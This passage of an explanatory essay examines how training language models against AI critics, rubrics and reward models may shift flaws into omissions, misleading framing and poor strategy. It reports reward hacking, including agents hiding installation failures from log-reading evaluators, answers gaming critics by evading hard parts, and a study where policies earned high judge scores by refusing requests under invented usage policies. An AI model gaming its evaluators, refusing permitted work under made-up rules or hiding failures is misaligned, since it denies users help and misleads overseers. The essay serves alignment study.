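# How training against AI critics can shift flaws into omissions, framing and strategy

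## What is a local critique, and which flaws fall outside it?

AI critics are language models that read another model's output and describe what is wrong with it. Developers use them, along with checklists and programs that check claims one by one, to evaluate AI systems and increasingly to train them, by giving the model a higher score when the evaluator finds less wrong. Most of these evaluators report defects individually, such as a wrong date or an insecure line of code. The worry is that training will remove the defects an evaluator can point to, while weaknesses that aren't in any particular passage, such as an omitted fact or a bad plan carried out well, will remain or become more common.

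### Training a model on a score

In reinforcement learning, a system tries something, receives a number called the reward, and adjusts so that whatever earned more reward becomes more likely. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, illustrates this with a thermostat that starts by switching the heater on and off at random, earns a point whenever the room is within two degrees of the target, and after many attempts settles on a sensible rule, called its policy. A language model is itself a policy. It assigns a probability to every possible answer to a prompt, and training shifts those probabilities. Usually the model writes a complete answer and gets one reward for all of it, so the reward doesn't show which sentence earned it.

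A program can often score a sum or a piece of code, but it can't score a letter or a piece of advice, so developers turned to people. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers, and developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict which answer people would prefer. The reward model then scores the policy's answers during training. This score is called a proxy reward because it stands in for quality, but it doesn't always rise when quality does. Training past the point where the two rise together is called over-optimisation. Lambert gives the example of models that learn to write long, confident-sounding answers that score well but don't help anyone.

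The usual brake is a penalty for drifting away from the model that training started from. Without it, as *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains, the policy may exploit the reward model's errors. Training then maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\,r(x,y)\,\big]\;-\;\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)$$

where *x* is the prompt, *y* the answer, *r* the reward, π the policy and π_ref the starting model. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. Here it is the average, over the policy's own answers, of log π(*y*|*x*) − log π_ref(*y*|*x*), so it is zero if nothing has changed and large if the policy often writes things the starting model would hardly ever have written. A bigger β means a tighter leash.

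The KL penalty limits how far the policy moves from the starting model, whether or not the move is an improvement. Suppose a third of the starting model's answers already skip some awkward subject. A policy that always skips it, and changes nothing else, incurs a penalty of β × ln 3, or about 1.1β per answer. The penalty for gibberish is far larger. So the KL penalty guards fairly well against nonsense but only weakly against habits the starting model already had.

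### Why evaluators need help

RLHF works only as well as the people comparing a model's answers can judge them. OpenAI's *AI-written critiques help humans notice flaws* (2022) argues that nobody reliably spots every bug in a codebase or every factual error in a long essay, so a model may learn to produce answers that look good but contain errors people keep missing. The problem gets worse as models improve, because the remaining mistakes are subtler. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024), paid contractors took a median of around fifty minutes to review a short piece of model-written code.

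AI feedback is also available in large volumes and at low cost. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) reports that by October 2025 OpenAI's automated code reviewer was handling more than 100,000 proposed code changes a day from outside the company, as well as every change inside it. Lambert puts the cost of one human preference judgment at a dollar or more, and one from a strong AI model at under a cent.

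The idea of using AI to help people judge AI predates all of these systems. In *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) proposed a method they called recursive reward modeling. People train a first agent on a task simple enough for them to evaluate unaided. That agent then helps them evaluate a second agent on a harder task, the second helps with a third, and so on. The paper's example is an agent that writes a fantasy novel. Reading whole novels to score them is too slow, so assistants summarise the plot, check the grammar, trace character development and assess the flow of the prose. Each of these jobs is easier than writing a novel, so people can train the assistants in the ordinary way.

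The scheme splits one judgment into several. Leike and colleagues warned that the split has to be exhaustive, because the new agent may push any aspect that nobody assesses in an arbitrary direction. If no assistant checks whether the novel is boring, nothing in training stops it from being boring. They hoped to have one agent propose the split and another criticise it by naming the aspects it left out. That second agent would be criticising the list of checks rather than the novel.

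Critics can enter training in several ways. A person may read the critique before rating the answer, or an AI evaluator's verdict may become the reward directly, with no person involved. The model may also revise its answer to meet the critique, and developers then train it on the revision. Anthropic's Constitutional AI includes a stage like this, in which a model checks its answers against written principles and revises them. In all of these cases, a flaw the critic doesn't mention is unlikely to affect the result unless a person notices it independently.

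### What makes a critique local

*Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh and colleagues, 2022) defines the critique task very broadly. The critic receives a question and an answer and writes a criticism of the answer, which need not address a particular passage. CriticGPT, the code critic that McAleese and colleagues built at OpenAI, is narrower by design. It quotes a piece of the answer, comments on it, then quotes another. One version forces the model to start a new quotation before each further comment, and adds a bonus for every passage quoted when it chooses among candidate critiques.

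In a published example, the task was to write a function that opens files only if they are inside a directory called "/safedir". The code checked whether the file's path started with those characters. CriticGPT quoted that line and pointed out that files in a similarly named directory would also pass the check ("/safedir2" starts with the same characters), as would certain links between files. It also suggested a safer function.

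A local critique points to one identifiable passage, claim or step and explains what is wrong with it. OpenAI's *Finding GPT‑4’s mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024) lists among its limitations that the work covers "errors that can be pointed out in one place" and leaves errors dispersed across an answer for future work. McAleese and colleagues likewise note that real bugs may run across many lines of a program, a case they did not investigate.

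Locality is a property of the critique rather than the critic, since the same model can write both local and non-local critiques. In a representative example from Saunders and colleagues, a model had summarised the setting of a story as a medieval kingdom, and the critique was that the answer should mention that the kingdom is in a video game. This critique clearly identifies an omission. A non-local flaw can therefore be noticed and described, but an evaluator who only checks whether each passage is right will miss it, because no single passage contains it.

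### A memo with nothing wrong in it

An invented example makes the difference concrete. A manager has asked for advice on a payroll supplier and receives this:

> Supplier B has quoted £410,000 over three years, 18% less than the £500,000 we would pay our present supplier. Four of the five customers we rang rated its support good or excellent. Moving our records would take about ten weeks. The contract fixes the price for the full three years. I recommend that we sign with Supplier B.

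Every sentence in the memo is true, but the memo omits the contract's £120,000 charge for returning the records in a form another supplier can use.

A sentence-by-sentence critic finds that the figures match the two quotes, the support ratings match the notes of the phone calls, and the memo describes the price clause correctly. It objects only to "about ten weeks" for the move, because Supplier B's own plan gives ten to twelve. The writer corrects the figure, the critic has no further objections, and the memo gets full marks.

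A good adviser would tell the manager not to sign yet. Moving to Supplier B saves £90,000, but moving away again costs £120,000, so once the fixed price ends, Supplier B can raise its price a lot before leaving makes sense. The adviser would suggest getting the charge removed from the contract first, or asking the current supplier to match the quote.

Although one could locate this flaw in the memo's last sentence, where the recommendation is unsound, a critic can only recognize it by bringing in a fact from outside the memo and weighing it against everything in the memo. The repair is to add something, and possibly to reverse the advice, rather than to correct that sentence. The boundary is soft, because the flaw in the "/safedir" line was also a missing precaution, although the code had one obvious place for it.

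The memo as written suffers from an omission. Small changes to it produce the other flaws that escape a local critique.

Suppose it did mention the charge, in the words "Supplier B guarantees the return of all our records for a set fee of £120,000". That sentence is accurate, but it is misleading framing because it presents a cost as a benefit.

Or suppose the company plans to take payroll in-house next year. The right advice would then be to extend the current contract by twelve months, so the memo's careful comparison of two suppliers would be a poor overall approach.

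An error can also be spread across several parts. If the price is based on 400 employees, the timetable on 250 and the training budget on 300, each figure may be correct for some date or office. The whole is still wrong, because the parts do not describe the same company.

Some of these flaws are probably harder to catch than others. A critic that sees the whole document can compare headcounts. To catch the framing, it has to work out what a reader would come away believing. It can only catch the poor approach by thinking of an alternative that the document doesn't mention.

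### Checklists

A checklist can turn some of these flaws into questions with a yes or no answer. In AI training such a list is a rubric: a set of weighted criteria written for one prompt. A verifier, usually another language model, decides whether the answer meets each criterion, and the total is the reward. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, give the formula

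$$R=\frac{\sum_{w_k>0} w_k\,g_k+\sum_{w_k<0}|w_k|\,(1-g_k)}{\sum_k |w_k|}$$

in which *w_k* is the weight of criterion *k*, and *g_k* is 1 if the verifier judges that the criterion holds and 0 if not. Negative weights mark things the answer should avoid.

For the invented memo, a rubric might give 5 points for comparing prices, 3 for reporting what other customers think and 2 for a timetable, with a weight of −2 on misstating a figure. The corrected memo scores 12 out of 12, for a reward of 1. If the rubric adds a criterion worth 5 points, "states the cost of leaving the contract", the same memo scores 12 out of 17, or about 0.71. The omission now lowers the reward because the rubric's writer thought to include that criterion.

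Rubric designers do try to anticipate such things. The instructions for generating rubrics in *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) include an "essential" category for facts whose absence invalidates an answer, and a "pitfall" category for common mistakes and omissions. Rubrics can also hold criteria about the whole answer. One that Lambert reprints, for a prompt about museum exhibits, requires exactly five artifacts with no redundancy among them. A rubric is therefore not strictly local, but it resembles a local critic because it checks for defects one at a time and does not penalise a flaw that matches no criterion. A rubric-free judge compares whole answers without a list, so it may detect and penalise a flaw nobody anticipated.

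### Three claims that are easy to confuse

"Training against critics shifts flaws into omissions and framing" can mean at least three things.

The composition claim is that, after training against local critiques, a larger share of the remaining flaws is non-local. The growth claim is that this training makes non-local flaws more frequent. The net-harm claim is that the policy's outputs are worse overall after training than before.

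Some invented counts, per hundred memos, show how far apart these are:

| | Local flaws | Non-local flaws | Non-local share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 80 | 20 | 20% |
| After training, case A | 10 | 20 | 67% |
| After training, case B | 10 | 35 | 78% |

In case A, the composition claim is true and the growth claim is false. The critic removed most of the flaws it could detect and left the rest unchanged, so the memos are better unless the remaining flaws became more serious. The change in composition follows almost arithmetically from removing only the detectable flaws, so we should expect it wherever local critics work at all.

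In case B the growth claim is also true, and something in training must have produced the extra fifteen, but the total has still fallen from 100 flaws to 45. Whether the memos are worse depends on how serious the flaws are, since one missing exit charge can matter more than many wrong dates.

The claims also need different evidence, and each experiment below is evidence only about the claims it tests. Testing the composition claim requires classifying the remaining flaws as local or non-local. Testing growth requires an evaluator that looks for non-local flaws to count them before and after training. Testing net harm requires comparing whole outputs, preferably with a held-out evaluator, meaning a judge or set of criteria whose verdicts were never used as a training signal.

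Evidence about critics alone can't show whether training against them shifts flaws into omissions, framing or strategy. McAleese and colleagues wrote that the ideal test would compare the code written by policies trained with and without critic assistance. They judged that test too expensive and assumed that the policy would improve if contractors caught more bugs.

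## Why would training against critics move flaws instead of removing them?

Training against a critic rewards a policy for answers in which the critic finds nothing wrong. Good answers earn that reward, but so do answers with mistakes that are hard to notice and answers that skip the parts where the policy usually goes wrong.

Saunders and colleagues set out an early version of the argument in an appendix they labelled "highly speculative". They compared three abilities of a model: generating good answers, discriminating between good and bad ones, and critiquing, which means explaining to a person what is wrong with a bad answer. Being good at one of these doesn't guarantee being good at the others. For example, somebody may know how to smile for a photograph without being able to explain why another person's smile looks fake. With stories, though, criticising a poor plot is easier than writing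 a good one.

Suppose people can judge the answers to some difficult task only after reading a critique. If the model generates better than it critiques, it can write some good answers without always being able to explain why a worse answer is worse, so the worse answer goes unpenalised. Saunders and colleagues concluded that optimising for answers that escape criticism would produce answers that look good to people but aren't. Their own data hinted faintly at this, since choosing the best of eight answers by critique possibly did worse than choosing the best of four. They proposed training the critic until it critiques at least as well as the policy generates.

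This argument treats critiquing as a single ability, so it predicts misleading answers without predicting how they will mislead. To get from there to omissions and framing, we have to add that critics catch some kinds of flaw more often than others. The full argument then runs:

1. A policy's answers to the same prompt vary. Some have local flaws, while others leave something out, mislead, or take a poor approach.
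2. The critic notices local flaws more often than non-local ones.
3. Only flaws that the critic notices lower the reward, so training removes local flaws faster. This gives the composition claim.
4. Some ways of avoiding local flaws create non-local ones. An answer that skips a hard calculation can't get it wrong. If this happens often enough, the growth claim follows.
5. The new flaws do more damage than the old ones did. This gives the net-harm claim.

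### Silenced error messages

John Wentworth, in *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails* (2022), illustrates the problem using the example of a software executive who worries about errors. The executive pays developers a bonus for changes that reduce error messages on the manager's dashboard and docks their pay for changes that increase them. The developers stop writing code that reports errors, so the software fails silently and the dashboard looks better. Customers notice no difference at first, but their experience probably gets worse as undetected problems pile up.

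Wentworth argues that RLHF works the same way, fixing some problems and making the others less visible. People systematically overlook certain kinds of mistakes, so training favours answers whose mistakes are of those kinds. This can happen even if the model is neither clever nor trying to deceive anyone.

One objection is that companies create such incentives all the time, yet humanity has survived. Wentworth replies that large organisations do hide problems at every level, often without anyone consciously trying to, and that the public tends to find out after a disaster. On this view, humanity has survived only because twentieth-century human capabilities made it hard to wipe out the species.

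That reply is about extinction, and it supports the claim that hiding is common, but it doesn't settle whether the bonus makes the software worse. Silencing an error takes a developer a minute, whereas fixing the bug may take a week. If fixing were quicker, the same bonus would improve the software. The executive can also learn about repeated failures from customers who complain or leave, so the damage depends on whether anyone listens to them.

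### Is judging an answer easier than writing one?

Jan Leike, in *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* (2022), gives the main reason for expecting critics to keep up. He argues that evaluation is easier than generation in most domains. Football fans can tell who is winning without being able to play, and shoppers can compare smartphones they could never build. A paper for NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, takes over 1,000 hours to write and perhaps 12 hours to review. Even so, separate reviewing committees agree 77% of the time on whether to accept a paper.

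The NeurIPS figure is less reassuring than it looks, because two committees that each accepted a quarter of the papers at random would agree on 62.5% of them. More importantly, reviewers who share a blind spot will agree with each other, so their agreement can't reveal it.

Leike himself lists exceptions. Signing your name is easier than telling whether a signature is genuine. Nutritional supplements often contain less of the active ingredient than the label promises, and shoppers can't tell without lab equipment, so many poor products are sold. He also warns that inputs designed to fool an evaluator may be much harder to judge than ordinary ones. For example, Go programs that beat every human have lost to simple exploits.

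That caveat is the central objection in a comment under *A minimal viable product for alignment*, a forum post about an earlier version of Leike's plan. Optimising for proposals that look promising to a reviewer also selects for proposals that fool them. How well people judge ordinary answers is therefore weak evidence of how well they will judge answers selected for passing review.

Even if Leike is right that judging work is generally easier than producing it, training against critics could still shift flaws, because a reviewer may catch nine wrong dates for every missing clause. Another of Wentworth's examples is a cheap fusion generator, designed by an AI for home use, that works exactly as advertised. Nobody thinks to ask whether it could easily be turned into a bomb, so the AI never mentions it. Testing whether the generator works is easy, but it wouldn't prompt anyone to ask about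 bombs.

### When flaws are independent

Some invented numbers show what a lopsided critic does. Suppose it flags 90% of local errors and 10% of omissions. Half of a policy's drafts contain a local error and 30% contain an omission, and neither makes the other more likely. Training keeps only the drafts that the critic doesn't flag. Among those,

$$P(\text{local error})=\frac{0.5\times0.1}{0.5\times0.1+0.5}\approx 9\%,\qquad P(\text{omission})=\frac{0.3\times0.9}{0.3\times0.9+0.7}\approx 28\%.$$

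Both kinds of flaw have become rarer, and the total has fallen from 80 to 37 per hundred drafts. But omissions have risen from 38% to 75% of all flaws. The composition claim is true here, and the growth and net-harm claims are false.

More selection increases the contrast. If the critic reads afresh in each round, every round multiplies the odds of an omission by 0.9 and the odds of a local error by 0.1. After ten rounds, only 13% of drafts contain an omission and almost none contain a local error. Someone who saw only the final drafts would find that almost every flaw was an omission, and might blame training for the omissions even though it had more than halved them.

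### When avoiding one flaw causes another

Now suppose that the policy writes two kinds of answer. Full answers tackle the hard part of the question, and half of them contain a local error. Evasive answers leave the hard part out. Only 10% of these contain a local error, but all of them have an omission. The critic is the same as before, so the chances of passing are

$$\text{full: } 1-0.9\times0.5=0.55,\qquad \text{evasive: } (1-0.9\times0.1)\times(1-0.1)\approx0.82.$$

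Suppose also that 20% of answers are evasive at the start, and that each round of selection makes each kind of answer more or less common in proportion to its pass rate. The two kinds keep their own error rates throughout, because the policy can choose whether to attempt the hard part but not whether it succeeds. Per hundred answers, this gives:

| Rounds of selection | Evasive answers | Answers that pass | Local errors | Omissions | Omissions as share of flaws |
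|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 60 | 42 | 20 | 32% |
| 1 | 27 | 62 | 39 | 27 | 41% |
| 4 | 55 | 70 | 28 | 55 | 66% |
| 10 | 93 | 80 | 13 | 93 | 88% |

The critic's scores improve and the number of local errors falls in every round. But the flaws shift toward omissions, and their total rises from 62 to 106 because omissions increase by more than local errors decrease.

Whether the answers are worse overall depends on how much harm skipping a question does. If a wrong drug dose could kill someone, openly declining to give a dose may be better than giving one with an even chance of being wrong. But the evasive answer may be much worse if the reader doesn't realise that anything is missing, as with the exit charge in the payroll memo.

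Evasion loses its advantage once the critic catches enough omissions. If the critic catches a share *c* of them, evasive answers pass with probability 0.91 × (1 − *c*), which drops to 0.55 when *c* is about 40%. So the critic can remove the advantage without catching omissions as reliably as it catches local errors.

The incentive to evade comes from the critic being better at finding local errors than omissions, so better fact-checking alone can create it. A much worse critic that catches only 10% of each kind of flaw would pass 95% of full answers and 89% of evasive ones, so training would favour full answers. If this critic then improved at finding local errors but not omissions, training would start to favour evasive answers once the critic caught about a quarter of the local errors.

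*The Critic Can Hurt* (2026) found a similar pattern in automated machine learning, where a program searches for a good configuration of a learning system and a critic steers the search. The critic's random mistakes only wasted rounds, because the search kept the best configuration found so far, but mistakes that consistently steered it away from good configurations harmed the result. A weak critic typically lowered a standard accuracy measure by about 0.03, about six times the largest gain from good guidance. No language model was trained to write in these experiments, so they support the point about systematic error but provide no direct evidence about omissions.

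The incentive also depends on how capable the policy is. If full answers contained local errors only 20% of the time, they would pass as often as evasive answers do. So we should expect evasion mainly on questions that the policy often gets wrong, and a more capable model might stop evading questions that it used to get wrong.

A KL penalty slows this drift but doesn't change its direction. Under the penalty, the best policy multiplies the starting probability of each kind of answer by exp(*r*/β), where *r* is its average reward, and then rescales. If a pass earns 1 and a flag earns 0, evasive answers make up 25% of the total at β = 1 and 79% with a weaker penalty of β = 0.1.

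### Goodhart's law

In this example, an answer that passed the critic had a 66% chance of being free of flaws before selection but only a 4% chance after ten rounds, even though the critic hadn't changed.

This is an instance of Goodhart's law. In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart observed, writing about British monetary policy, that a statistical pattern tends to break down once somebody uses it as a means of control. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart’s Law*, distinguish four ways in which this can happen:

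- **Regressional:** selecting for a high score also selects for luck, because the score is partly noise.
- **Extremal:** selection reaches unusual cases where the old link between score and goal no longer holds.
- **Causal:** somebody acts on the score directly, like a teacher who changes grades without teaching anything.
- **Adversarial:** another party with different goals exploits the measure.

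The example with independent flaws is close to the regressional variant, since some drafts pass because the critic missed a flaw by chance. The evasive answers are closer to the extremal variant. Passing is decent evidence of quality only while evasive answers are rare, and selection shifts the policy until they are the norm.

This distinction matters for the claim that training against critics does net harm. *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* (2023) considers a score that equals true quality plus an independent error. Selecting for high scores then never gives a worse result than picking at random. If extreme errors are very rare, as in a normal distribution, harder selection keeps improving quality. If extreme errors are common enough compared with extreme quality, quality rises at first and then falls back to the average, because the highest scores come almost entirely from large errors.

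Even an unbiased evaluator can select answers that are worse than randomly chosen ones if its errors are related to answer quality. The post therefore implies that anyone arguing for net harm from training against critics must show that the answers critics overrate tend to be bad. It also identifies the difficulty of evaluation as a crux in Wentworth's disagreement with Leike and Paul Christiano, one of the inventors of RLHF.

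### What the reward leaves out

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models a person who gives a machine a reward that covers only some of the attributes of the world the person cares about. The machine maximizes that reward. More of any attribute is always better, but every attribute uses some of a limited supply of resources.

Their first theorem is that if this process settles, every attribute missing from the reward ends up at its lowest possible value. If a missing attribute were still above its minimum, the machine could lower it slightly and use the freed resources to improve one that the reward includes. That would raise the reward, so the process can't have settled.

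The paper's example is a system that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. The total value is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares can't exceed 100. Suppose that each starts at 4 (an invented figure), for a total of 16, that none can fall below zero, and that the reward counts only revenue and engagement quality. At first, revenue and quality can both rise to about 5.8 while the others stay at 4, which brings the total to 19.7. After that, they can rise further only if the others fall. In the end, revenue and quality reach about 7.1 each and the other two fall to zero. The total is then 14.1, lower than at the start.

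Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell point out that an attribute's minimum may be tolerable, so driving it there isn't necessarily bad. Their second theorem gives two conditions under which any fixed reward that leaves out an attribute eventually leads to unlimited harm. Changing the world far enough in any direction must lead to a state that is either impossible or undesirable, and the minimum of some omitted attribute must be low enough.

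A critic that checks individual sentences doesn't assess completeness, so a memo writer with limited space or effort can give up completeness to gain accuracy. But the theorems assume optimisation to the limit, and real training stops much earlier, possibly while the total is still rising.

*When is Goodhart catastrophic?* uses a model whose limits are fixed in advance. A comment under it objects that the model leaves no room for gains in efficiency. This is slightly overstated, since the slack in the example allowed revenue and quality to rise at nobody's expense. But a language model can move its limits by learning to get the hard part right, and may then become both more accurate and more complete.

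Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell offer two remedies. The machine can hold the unmentioned attributes constant, which is difficult when nobody has listed them. Or the person can keep updating the reward to mention whichever attributes matter most at that point. They prove that updating works if the machine wastes no resources and the updates come before the world has changed much. In practice, according to the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), retraining reward models on new human feedback slows over-optimisation, but each round helps less than the one before.

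### An evaluator who sees only part of the work

The manager who reads the payroll memo has never seen the supplier's contract. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) formally studies this kind of situation, in which the policy sees everything that happens but the human evaluator sees only part of it, such as a log file, and forms a belief about the rest. The evaluator compares pieces of work and tends to prefer whichever seems better given that belief. With unlimited comparisons, ordinary RLHF maximises how good the work looks to the evaluator (*J*_obs) instead of how good it is (*J*).

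For any piece of work, the overestimation error is the amount by which its apparent value exceeds its true value, or zero if it doesn't. The underestimation error is the same thing in the other direction. Lang and colleagues use these to define two failures, always relative to some other policy:

- **Deceptive inflation:** the policy's work looks better, and the evaluator overestimates it by more on average.
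- **Overjustification:** the policy's work is worse, and the evaluator underestimates it by less on average. The policy has spent something of value on making a good impression.

Their Theorem 4.5 assumes that the same events always produce the same observations. Take a policy whose work looks as good as possible but isn't the best, and compare it with a policy whose work is the best but doesn't look it. The policy that looks best must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both. The reason is that, for any policy π,

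$$J_{\text{obs}}(\pi)-J(\pi)=\bar E^{+}(\pi)-\bar E^{-}(\pi),$$

where Ē⁺ is the average overestimation and Ē⁻ the average underestimation. The policy that looks best has a higher *J*_obs and a lower *J* than the one that is best, so the left side is larger for it. Then overestimation must have gone up or underestimation must have gone down.

In one of their examples, an AI agent installs software and an evaluator reads the log. The agent can add a command that discards error messages. When the log is blank, the evaluator can't tell whether the agent hid a failure or never tried. Suppose, using invented values, that the evaluator scores a visible failure −5, a hidden failure −6, and no attempt 0. If the evaluator believes with probability *p* that a blank log means a hidden failure, it gives a blank log an expected score of −6*p*. Hiding a failure therefore scores better than showing it unless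 *p* is at least about 83%.

An evaluator that penalizes missing information too readily creates the opposite problem. In another example, a successful installation normally leaves nothing in the log. If the evaluator treats an empty log as evidence that the agent skipped the job, the agent learns to print long logs that users don't want. A critic that penalizes every short answer for possible omissions could likewise encourage padding, so critics need to distinguish harmful omissions from sensible ones.

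The theorem doesn't give the size of either failure. It also describes a policy that perfectly maximises appearances, which real training only approximates. The failures are sometimes avoidable. In four small test cases, a learner that accounted for the evaluator's limited view found the best policy in three, while ordinary RLHF found it in none.

### What happens to quality as the score rises

Gao, Schulman and Hilton made the classic measurement of over-optimisation in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). Human judgments were too expensive, so they used a large reward model as the "gold" standard of quality. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers, then trained smaller proxy reward models on those labels. They optimised against the proxies with reinforcement learning and with best-of-*n* sampling, in which a policy writes *n* answers and the proxy picks the highest-scoring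 one.

As the proxy's score rose, the gold score went up and then came down. If *d* is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, the gain in gold score followed

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}=d\,(\alpha-\beta d),\qquad R_{\text{RL}}=d\,(\alpha-\beta\log d).$$

The constants α and β depend on the size of the proxy, among other things, and this β is unrelated to the KL penalty. For best-of-*n*, quality peaks at *d* = α/2β and returns to its starting level at *d* = α/β, where the KL divergence is four times its value at the peak. Adding a KL penalty to reinforcement learning had the same effect as stopping early, ending training at a different point on the same curve.

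Gao and colleagues show that if the proxy's only fault were independent, well-behaved noise, the gold score would keep rising with the proxy's. It fell instead, so something in their experiments was closer to the evasive answers than to the independent flaws. But they measured only a single score for each answer, so the curve is evidence of net harm from optimising too far, but doesn't show whether that harm came from omissions, framing or something else.

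Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, worked out how much training a given amount of feedback can support. In their model, the gain in true quality can be at most

$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}},$$

where σ is the spread in quality between answers, *K* the allowed KL divergence, *M* the number of comparisons behind the proxy, and *p* the fraction of all possible answers that suit a given prompt. The logarithm makes extra feedback surprisingly weak. With *p* = 1, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises the limit by only about 37%. Experiments with a gold model of 70 billion parameters fitted the predicted dependence on *M* closely. Aouad and colleagues conclude that *K* should grow roughly in step with log(*pM*), since going further risks over-optimisation. Their feedback came from comparisons of whole answers, though. Feedback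 from a critic that systematically misses omissions might do worse than this formula suggests, however much of it there is.

These studies used reward models that output a number. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, ran a similar experiment with language models as judges. They trained smaller judges to match the scores of a large "gold" judge, gpt-oss-120b. Some of these judges gave a score straight away, and others reasoned in writing first. Training against the judges that didn't reason reproduced the earlier pattern, in which the training score kept rising while the gold judge's score started to fall.

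With the reasoning judges, the gold judge's scores rose to very high levels. Liu and colleagues read the answers and found that the policy had learned to earn these scores by refusing the request, inventing a usage policy that the request supposedly violated, and adding a statement that the refusal was appropriate. This also worked on a different judge, GPT-4.1, in the creative-writing part of a popular benchmark. There, a small 8-billion-parameter model beat Gemini 2.0 Flash about 90% of the time and ranked above much stronger models.

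A refusal is an extreme form of evasion because it gives a critic no sentences to fault. This result only loosely supports a shift away from local flaws, since the judges scored whole answers and a critic that checked individual claims could have caught the invented policy. It shows more clearly that a high gold score didn't mean good answers, because the gold judge had the same weakness as the judges trained to imitate it. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) similarly reports that systems which automatically rewrite prompts to satisfy a judge learned to mimic the judge's phrasing.

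Training may make such tricks more common rather than invent them. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) examined reinforcement learning with automatic tests that wrongly accept some incorrect answers. Nine of eleven types of error were at least as common among the starting model's wrongly accepted answers as they were after training. Among all of the starting model's answers, every type was rarer than after training. The faulty tests had selected errors that the model already made, and there was no sign that it got better at exploiting the tests as training went on. This part of the study was exploratory, and its small sample could have hidden a modest improvement.

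Evasive answers spread this way in the invented example. A fifth of the answers were evasive from the start, and selection made them more common. If this is typical, developers could look for likely omissions in a model's answers before training begins. But Liu and colleagues trained their models for up to 1,200 steps, and it seems unlikely that the models often invented usage policies before then. Long training against a judge may produce evasions that nobody would have seen by inspecting the starting model.

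## What do AI critics catch before anything is trained against them?

The argument that training shifts flaws depends on critics catching local flaws more often than omissions and misleading framing. Researchers can check this without training a policy by giving critics ordinary answers and recording which flaws they find.

### Flaws in summaries

Later work on AI critics builds on a study by Saunders and colleagues, which used short summaries. Each task had a passage, a question about one aspect of it, and an answer of up to a paragraph. Paid labellers wrote down as many criticisms of the answer as they could. Half the time they worked alone, and half the time they also saw eight critiques written by a model, which they could adopt, edit or ignore. Some answers came from the same model, some from people answering honestly, and some from people who had planted a flaw that was hard to spot.

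Labellers found about 50% more flaws with the model's help. The share of the model's own answers that they criticised rose from 54% without help to 78% with it, and their average rating fell from 5.6 to 4.9 out of 7.

Labellers might have accepted bad suggestions, so the planted flaws are a better test, because the person who planted each flaw had written down what it was. Labellers with AI help found the planted flaw 45% of the time, compared with 27% for those without (each figure has a standard error of about five points). The people who planted the flaws judged 71% of criticisms valid with help and 73% without, so the extra criticisms were not noticeably worse. Even with help, labellers missed more than half of the planted flaws, on a task that takes at most about ten minutes.

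Most of the model's critiques were about content missing from the summary. The model's help also increased labellers' criticisms of missing content more than their criticisms of inaccuracies. These results count against the claim that critics overlook omissions.

### When a critic can look up what is missing

Omissions were unusually easy to identify in this task because the passage contains everything that could belong in the summary, and the question determines which parts to include. A critic can pick out the relevant facts and look for each one in the answer. In another of the study's tasks, alphabetizing a list of words, a critic could catch a missing word by checking the original list.

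The payroll memo has no such list. The exit charge is in a contract that the critic may not have been given. Even with the contract, the critic would have to work out which of its many clauses mattered, because the manager only asked for advice on a supplier. And it would find no document showing that the company should extend its current contract instead of changing supplier. The result on summaries is therefore good evidence about tasks where a source determines the content, but weak evidence about advice and plans.

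How often a critic complains about omissions also doesn't measure how many it catches. Every summary leaves something out, so a critic can nearly always find an omission to complain about and could still miss most of the important ones. The largest gain from the model's help was in finding minor flaws.

*AbsenceBench* (2025) gives language models a document and a copy with some parts removed, and asks them to identify what was removed. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) compares these results with the same models' ability to spot added text. The models' F1 scores, which combine the share of changes a model finds with the share of its reports that are correct, ranged from 86.2% to 99.5% on additions, depending on the type of document. Scores were an average of 56.9% lower on omissions.

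Oddly, the task got harder when less text was missing. Models did much better when a placeholder marked each gap. *AbsenceBench* presents this improvement as support for the idea that attention, the mechanism language models use to relate pieces of text to each other, handles missing text poorly because there is nothing to attend to.

Those models were from mid-2025, and a deleted line is simpler than a neglected consideration. But *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, from August 2026, found that AI judges still overlooked omissions in AI-written notes of medical consultations. In one example, a judge that assessed each note as a whole passed all three versions, while a procedure that looked for each fact separately found a missing fact. Like a summary, though, a medical note can be checked against its source, which is what the doctor and patient said.

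The same paper cites an experiment in which physicians reviewed notes with planted errors and caught omissions about as often as objective errors. It concludes that the blind spot for omissions is specific to AI judges. If that is right, replacing physicians with AI judges could create an incentive to omit things.

### Detecting a flaw without being able to describe it

A critic may also detect that an answer is flawed but fail to explain why. Saunders and colleagues measured this by having a model write two answers to the same question and then choosing between them in two ways:

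- **By verdict:** the model estimates how likely each answer is to contain a flaw, and the answer with the lower estimate wins.
- **By critique:** the model writes a critique of each answer, people judge whether the critique is valid and how serious the flaw is, and the answer with the less serious flaw wins.

If choosing by verdict gives better answers, the model has some knowledge of quality that doesn't reach its critiques. Saunders and colleagues call the difference in quality the discriminator–critique gap:

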